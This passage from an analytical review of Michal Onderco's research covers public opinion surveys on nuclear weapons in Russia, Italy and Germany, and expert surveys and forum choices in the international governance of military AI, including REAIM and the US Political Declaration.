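Smetana and Onderco have also run two surveys in Russia. Most earlier experiments on public support for nuclear strikes were American, and an influential one from 2013 had found Americans less averse to them than scholars had assumed. *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (Smetana and Onderco 2023) reports the first Russian survey, in which 1,507 people in 2021 read a story about Russia losing a war against NATO in the Baltic states. Some were randomly assigned a version with a nuclear strike and others a version with the same strike using conventional missiles, so any difference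 in approval could be attributed to the weapon. Russians were significantly more averse to the nuclear strike. They disapproved of a demonstration blast over an unpopulated area about as much as they did of the nuclear strike.

The second survey covered 1,600 people in June 2024, after more than two years of nuclear threats from Moscow. In *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Smetana and Onderco (2024) report that 29% would agree with a strike on a NATO base in Poland to avert defeat, compared with 28% in 2021. Support for a strike on a military target in Ukraine was about as low, even though the alternative in the scenario was losing Crimea. A nuclear demonstration over the Black Sea had more support, at 36%.

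This is good evidence that the threats did not make Russians as a whole more supportive of nuclear war. It is weaker evidence that individual Russians kept their views, because the respondents were different people each time and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Fear of the authorities may also have affected the answers, but it would more likely have led people to agree with a government decision to strike, so true support could be lower than 29%.

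### The film *Oppenheimer*

Disarmament campaigners hoped that *Oppenheimer*, the 2023 film about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, would win people over to their cause. Etienne and Onderco tested whether it did in Italy in a 2026 paper. They surveyed 1,003 Italians in April 2023, before the film came out there, and another 1,095 in September, of whom 214 had seen it.

People who saw the film were younger, better educated and more often male than everyone else, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Etienne and Onderco therefore compared viewers with similar people who had not seen the film, including the 674 who still planned to. They also used the April survey to estimate what likely viewers had thought beforehand.

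People who saw the film were more supportive of arms control negotiations, by 4% to 8% of the seven-point scale. Etienne and Onderco found no reliable effect on attitudes to the American bombs in Italy, to the spread of nuclear weapons or to their use. Even the arms control result is fragile, and it was statistically significant in 51 of the 90 versions of the before-and-after comparison they tried. Among people who had not seen the film, those who planned to see it also differed on arms control from those who did not plan to, in about a third of the tests. Publicity around the film or a failure to make the groups comparable could explain that difference.

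### Limits of hypothetical questions

None of these surveys can predict how people would react in a real nuclear crisis. Respondents know who attacked whom and what the strike is for, and they have nothing to lose, whereas in a crisis the facts would be uncertain, people would be frightened and political leaders would be telling them what to think. Onderco and Smetana left a direct Russian attack on Germany out of their German scenarios because it seemed too improbable, and they acknowledge that support for nuclear use might be higher after such an attack.

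Many people are also answering questions they have never considered. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the public's lack of knowledge and interest helps explain why its views differ from those of national security elites. This is consistent with the finding that a quarter of Germans did not know whether the bombs deter an attack. Some of those who did answer may have made up their minds on the spot.

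The surveys measure whether Germans believe the bombs deter Russia, but actual deterrence depends on what Russian leaders believe. The German government and the American president would make the decision, not the respondents, even those in parliament. Public opinion could still influence both. *Atomic Responsiveness* uses experiments with British parliamentarians and others to provide evidence that public opinion can both enable and constrain elites' preferences on nuclear use.

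### Why the bombs stay

Polls also give little information about how much people care, which is central to *Europe's Nuclear Umbrella*. Onderco asks why nuclear sharing continues in five countries although large parts of the public dislike it and many parties oppose it. He argues, as in his inaugural lecture, that few people pay attention to the policy, so officials and experts in the ministries control it.

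Onderco uses the political scientist Peter Mair's distinction between two pressures on leaders, responsiveness to what the public wants now and responsibility for the country's long-term needs and its promises to allies. In his account, officials lean towards responsibility. Their views come from expertise, and they would think it wrong to follow the polls. But they can't ignore the public altogether when so many people resent experts, so they make symbolic adjustments that acknowledge the criticism without changing the policy. He calls this "technocratic responsiveness", building on research in public administration.

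The Dutch and German governments have both responded to critics by engaging with the ban treaty, while keeping the bombs in their countries. Dutch campaigners collected more than 45,000 signatures in 2015 for a parliamentary debate on a national ban, and parliament then pressed the government to join the treaty negotiations. The government took part, against the wishes of NATO allies, and in 2017 cast the only vote against the text. In Germany, several parties called for the bombs' withdrawal before the 2021 election, according to *Permissive dissensus*. The new government agreed to attend the treaty's meetings as an observer, which puzzled outsiders because Germany was also buying aircraft to carry the bombs.

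Onderco studies all five host countries, though the chapters on parliamentary votes and campaigners leave out Turkey, which has had neither. His evidence comes from an unpublished survey in each country, party manifestos, the treaty campaign's efforts to win over city councils, allies' strategy documents and interviews with policy elites.

The examples fit the theory less well on who was in charge. The Dutch parliament made officials attend the negotiations. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Tweede Kamer*, Onderco and Joosen (2022) found no parliament in the host countries more active on the subject than the Dutch one. Horovitz and Onderco describe the German decision to observe the meetings as a compromise within the governing coalition. Ordinary bargaining between parties could explain both steps without a special role for officials. The theory is more persuasive on why the steps went no further,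 since officials had alliance commitments to defend and few voters were likely to punish them for defending them.

Critics of nuclear sharing call it undemocratic. One of the best known is Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris. His surveys found that most people in several European countries feel powerless over nuclear policy and underestimate how many fellow citizens support disarmament, according to a talk announcement by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Onderco replies that democracies often take decisions out of voters' hands, as they do with interest rates. One weakness of the comparison is that central banks publish and explain their decisions, while the Dutch government won't confirm that the country hosts nuclear bombs. Onderco has also criticised this secrecy, and he ends the book with suggestions for making the policy more legitimate.

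In *Europe's Nuclear Umbrella* (2026), Onderco declines to say whether the bombs should stay. Vipin Narang, a former American official, concludes in an endorsement for the book that policy elites should be able to continue nuclear sharing and, if necessary, shield it from public opinion.

### The 2026 report on Europe's options

While the book is about maintaining an American arrangement, *Mind the Deterrence Gap*, published in February 2026 by Onderco and the rest of the European Nuclear Study Group, considers what Europe could do if American support weakened. Its five options include a larger role for British and French forces and a common European deterrent. The group found none of the options good. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, it concluded that European leaders must urgently weigh them and fund the work needed to do so competently, because failing to face the trade-offs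 now could leave Europe dangerously exposed.

Public opinion would make some of these options difficult. Horovitz and Onderco cite 2022 surveys in which 70% to 90% of Germans opposed a German bomb. Miami Herald's *Do Europeans want US nuclear weapons in their countries?* reports a YouGov poll that found majorities in seven Western European countries against hosting American weapons, and little support for national arsenals.

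In 2023, Horovitz and Onderco expected German opinion to drift back, partly because they thought the war had probably strengthened America's position as Europe's protector, leaving Germans little reason to rethink nuclear weapons. The 2026 report by Bunde and colleagues, including Horovitz and Onderco, weakens that argument with a chapter on doubts about the American commitment.

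## Expert surveys and policy comparisons on new technologies and military AI

Onderco studies new technologies mostly by surveying specialists, rather than citizens, and by comparing the forums in which governments choose to negotiate.

### AI and nuclear decisions

In January 2021 Onderco and Madeline Zutt published *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* in Clingendael Spectator, a Dutch magazine on international affairs. Some American analysts were calling for a "dead hand", an AI system that would detect an incoming attack, decide on a response and direct it, because they feared that hypersonic missiles would leave people too little time to react. Russia had announced in 2011 that it had reactivated its own automated system, Perimetr, though Russia insists that a human is always in control. Other scholars wanted no AI in any part of nuclear command, arguing that algorithms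 cannot weigh the ethics of a decision and that speed leaves less time to reason.

Onderco and Zutt thought that enthusiasts placed blind faith in AI, and sceptics in people. The case for leaving everything to humans rests on the assumption that leaders will do anything to avoid a nuclear war, but behavioural research shows that some people take more risks when they face a bad outcome. Attitudes to risk also vary between cultures. Onderco and Zutt suggested using AI as an adviser that gives human decision-makers more accurate information in less time.

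They say less about how people and machines would correct each other's mistakes. They mention automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. An officer with only minutes to decide may well defer, and would then be no check on the machine. They also wrote that AI could not think contextually or question an order. This is less true of today's systems, but people are also more inclined to obey a more capable adviser.

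The policymakers they interviewed expected that humans would always make the decision to launch. Governments have since said similar things in public. Romansky (2025) reports in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* that talks between the United States and China in 2024 led to an agreement to emphasise human control over nuclear command.

The interviews were part of Onderco and Zutt's wider study of AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons, published in *Contemporary Security Policy* later in 2021. The pair surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers, and concluded that the new technologies destabilise deterrence by increasing nuclear risk but can also create opportunities for disarmament. In a webinar on the results, according to VCDNP, they reported that the vast majority of experts considered all three technologies destabilising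 and ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive. The experts did not expect any of the three to replace nuclear weapons.

VCDNP's summary gives the number of experts as 427. That may be the number Onderco and Zutt contacted, in which case about a fifth replied. In a later paper on emerging technologies and disarmament, Jaeck notes that the experts came mostly from the West. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how specialists in Russia or China see the danger.

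One opportunity was verification, where AI and remote sensing could help inspectors check that states are keeping an agreement. The study also led Onderco and Zutt to suggest that future arms control agreements concentrate on how states behave, because inspectors can't count AI or cyber capabilities the way they can count hypersonic missiles. They recommended wider use of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as crisis hotlines and information exchanges that make states less likely to misread each other. Four years later, Romansky made a detailed case for such measures in military AI.

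### The REMIT project

Much of Onderco's later work on military AI is part of REMIT (Reignite Multilateralism via Technology). Maastricht University leads the four-year project, which began in March 2023, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Reignite Multilateralism via Technology*. Its budget is almost €3 million, with €2.6 million from the EU and the rest from the British government. Onderco's part is a work package called "Geopolitics and Technology Governance", according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *EUR participates in a new innovative research project for a stronger Europe*. Other researchers in the project work on digital, financial and health technologies.

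REMIT aims to produce recommendations that help the EU revive international cooperation, so it starts from the belief that the EU should do more. Its researchers publish papers and test future scenarios with officials in workshops, and they scheduled the first workshop, on military AI, for June 2025 at Erasmus, according to CORDIS's *Reignite Multilateralism via Technology*. Erasmus warns in its announcement that without multilateral rules, others, notably China, will set the rules.

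Onderco's Erasmus University Rotterdam profile does not connect this research to his work on the 1995 NPT extension, so any link between the two is an inference.

### What European experts wanted in 2023

Between 24 October and 23 November 2023, researchers at Erasmus surveyed specialists about the EU's role in regulating military AI worldwide. They approached 2,996 people, and 479 (16%) responded. Onderco and three co-authors published the results in a working paper, *The EU and Military AI Governance* (Creutz, Javadi and colleagues, 2024).

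| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| The EU is willing to build a coalition for the global regulation of military AI | 73.2% |
| The EU is able to build such a coalition | 50.8% |
| The EU should establish a new multilateral set-up | 67.2% |
| Rivalry between the US and China hinders the EU's efforts | 60.6% |
| The EU should prioritise the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 59.5% |
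| The EU should not assess partners by whether they are democracies | 41.8% |
| The EU should prioritise bilateral cooperation | 39.0% |
| The EU should prioritise the Global South over the United States | 15.6% |

About 180 people, 6% of those approached, seem to have answered each question. These percentages can't be shares of all 479 respondents. On the first statement, for example, the most popular answer had 46.4%, but 222 of 479 would be 46.3% and 223 would be 46.6%. A total of 179 answers reproduces every percentage for that statement, and totals from 180 to 186 do the same for the other seven. The questions were one segment of a longer survey, and the other respondents may have skipped it or dropped out earlier.

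With so few answers, the margin of error is about seven points even for a random sample. The "slim majority" who thought the EU could build a coalition was probably 93 of 183 people, and would have disappeared if two of the 93 had answered differently. The 22-point gap between willingness and ability is too large to dismiss for the same reason.

The sample was also not random. The researchers compiled it from a European network of AI laboratories, 251 European research institutions, the top 50 European universities for politics, authors who had published on military AI in Europe, speakers at the 2023 REAIM summit, and people who had posted about the subject on X. Many of these people probably know about defence or AI without being specialists in both. REAIM speakers may also be unusually keen on new multilateral forums. The biggest problem is that nearly all the sources are European. Whether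 the EU can build a coalition depends on whether governments elsewhere would join it, and the survey mostly recorded Europeans' views on whether they would.

Creutz and colleagues sometimes read too much into the answers. They infer from the 73.2% result that most respondents shared a growing awareness of the need for international coordination. But the statement was about what the EU is willing to do, so a respondent could agree with it and still think a coalition pointless.

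The experts were clearer about partners. When asked to name the EU's primary partners on military AI, they mentioned the United States 76 times, Britain 47 times and China 6 times. They divided almost evenly on whether it should matter that a partner is a democracy. Creutz and colleagues concluded that the EU should work chiefly with like-minded states, while also using bilateral deals, small groups and the UN. This does little to rank priorities, but the survey could not have provided a ranking because the experts rated each venue separately.

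### REAIM or the American declaration?

Javadi and Onderco did choose in a commentary published the same month as the working paper. REAIM had begun with a summit in The Hague in February 2023, attended by 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. At the end, 57 states, including China, endorsed a nonbinding Call to Action on responsible use of military AI. On the last day, the United States unveiled its own Political Declaration, a nonbinding list of ten measures for states. By January 2024, 51 states had joined it, including every EU member.

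In *What does global military AI governance need?*, Javadi and Onderco (2024) considered REAIM a better route to global rules than the American declaration. Private companies and researchers develop much of the technology and so need a place in the discussion, but the declaration has none for them. They also saw the declaration as a tool of American strategy towards China, while REAIM could hold technical discussions away from US-Chinese rivalry. They wanted EU governments to fund REAIM until the UN could take over, and advised the US government that supporting REAIM would also help the declaration succeed.

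Their evidence about American motives is indirect, consisting largely of the declaration's timing, American restrictions on chip exports to China, and Washington's stated aim of defining irresponsible behaviour by states. But Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, reads the two initiatives the same way, contrasting a top-down declaration aimed at China with a less politicised, bottom-up REAIM. She considers the norms in both too abstract.

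REAIM has not managed to stay out of great-power politics. More than 60 states endorsed the text of its second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both the United States and China declined. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee 2026), delegates said that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. (Waldersee also writes that China had stayed out of the 2023 text, but both of Onderco's publications from February 2024 list it among the endorsers.)

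The 2026 text was also more demanding. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, rigorous testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If that was the main reason support fell, governments had backed REAIM earlier partly because it required little of them. This would be a more serious problem for Javadi and Onderco than a temporary dispute with Washington, because they saw REAIM as groundwork for a possible binding treaty.

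Javadi and Onderco were right, however, to worry about relying on the United States. They warned that the 2024 American election could affect every initiative between states, and Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, writes that the Trump administration has "torpedoed" the efforts led by the Biden administration. REAIM can continue without American leadership, since the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted its summits. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, want such middle powers to continue the work and suggest that REAIM take over some of the practical assistance previously offered under the declaration. Pearson asks how much these agreements can matter in practice while the strongest military powers openly sideline them. The agreements could still help the countries that sign them use AI more safely, but that would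 fall short of the global coalition Javadi and Onderco had in mind.

### Why EU governments go elsewhere

The EU's comprehensive law on AI, the AI Act, excludes military uses, which member states have mostly discussed in other forums. In *The European Union's missing voice*, Javadi, Onderco and Vanhoonacker (2025) find that the usual explanation, the EU's limited authority over defence, is insufficient, because the EU has strongly supported Ukraine since 2022 and has taken part in other arms control forums despite the same limits.

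Their alternative is forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to the international venue that best suits its aims. They compare venues by how binding the results are, from soft principles to enforceable rules, and by who takes part, from governments alone to a wide range of companies, researchers and campaigners. The Political Declaration and REAIM, for instance, are both non-binding but differ greatly in who can participate. A government that wants industry to take part but doesn't want legal obligations would therefore prefer REAIM, while one that wants a treaty has more reason to go to the UN.

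Javadi and colleagues used this framework to examine the preferences of Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands across the EU, the UN, REAIM and the Political Declaration between 2019 and 2024. They found that the four governments wanted different policies but converged on flexible forums of willing participants. In the researchers' view, this left the EU marginalised "not by default, but by design".

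The convergence was incomplete at first. Austria joined the American declaration but was one of only two EU members that did not endorse REAIM's first text. The Netherlands predictably preferred REAIM, which it had created. A study of less active members might find that some had no strategy and followed their allies.

"By design" could mean that governments deliberately kept the EU out, or that they chose forums they preferred and the EU's absence was a side effect. The military exemption in the AI Act is evidence of deliberate exclusion, since member states defended it on grounds of national sovereignty. A preference for REAIM is weaker evidence, because a government can attend a summit and still support EU work.

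Csernatoni argues that the EU should lead on military AI. The technology crosses borders and often comes from civilian products, so she thinks national rules will not be enough. She cites the European Defence Fund as proof that members can cooperate on defence. She proposes that the EU extend the AI Act's approach, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses, to military systems. Creutz and colleagues, including Onderco, suggested something similar in 2024.

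If Javadi and colleagues are right, better policy design won't be enough for these proposals to succeed, because the governments that would have to approve a larger EU role have preferred to work outside the EU. Romansky's proposals avoid some of this difficulty. She treats the AI Act mainly as a source of lessons for international talks, such as starting from specific risks and creating a body to oversee what states agree to, and she gives Europe's small and middle powers an important role. She also coordinates REAIM's global commission, so she has an interest in such talks succeeding.

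Javadi and colleagues studied a period that ended before Donald Trump returned to office. Forum shopping implies that states will switch venues when one stops serving their interests. With the United States stepping back and fewer countries signing REAIM's texts, some governments may now find the EU more attractive than they did in 2024.

### Coalitions and beliefs

Onderco's latest article with Javadi on the subject, *Understanding military AI governance through the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026), applies a theory of domestic policy that political scientists developed in the 1980s. In this theory, coalitions compete to shape each area of policy. Members of a coalition share beliefs about a problem, its causes and what governments should do about it, and they coordinate their efforts over years. A coalition can include officials, researchers, companies and campaigners. Policy may change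 when people learn something that alters their beliefs, or when an outside event such as an election strengthens one coalition against another.

The article appeared in a symposium that Onderco edited with Catherine Lo and Carolina Polito, alongside others on cyber warfare, gene editing in human embryos and 5G networks. In *Global governance of emerging technologies and the advocacy coalition framework*, Lo, Onderco and Polito (2026) explain that scholars of international relations have studied the geopolitics, economics and institutions of new technologies but paid less attention to how beliefs drive policy. The three are especially interested in communities of experts, who help to define a problem before governments have settled views on it.

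Onderco had been thinking about military AI in these terms for some time. Creutz and colleagues drew on the framework in 2024 and expected several coalitions to form around different models of regulation. They thought the coalition whose beliefs appealed most to other states and groups would become dominant. In a commentary that year, Javadi and Onderco described REAIM and the Political Declaration as two attempts to build such a coalition. In their account, Washington believed that military AI needed American leadership and that the main task was to influence the behaviour of states, above all China. REAIM's organisers believed that rules should grow out of a wider discussion among everyone who develops or uses the technology.

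It is harder to tell which governments belong to which coalition, because many endorsed both sides' texts. Every EU member joined the American declaration, and all but two endorsed REAIM's first text. The United States also endorsed REAIM's texts in 2023 and 2024. To separate the two camps, researchers would have to look beyond signatures to what governments say in negotiations, whom they work with and what they refuse to give up.

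States may also sign for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs about AI. A small ally might join the American declaration to please Washington, and several governments apparently held back at A Coruña because they were unsure about their relations with Washington. The theory Onderco used for the 1995 NPT conference, in which a country's influence depends on its connections, would explain such cases more easily. The Advocacy Coalition Framework should be better at explaining the behavior of researchers, companies and campaigners, who have fewer alliances to protect and can act more freely on their beliefs.
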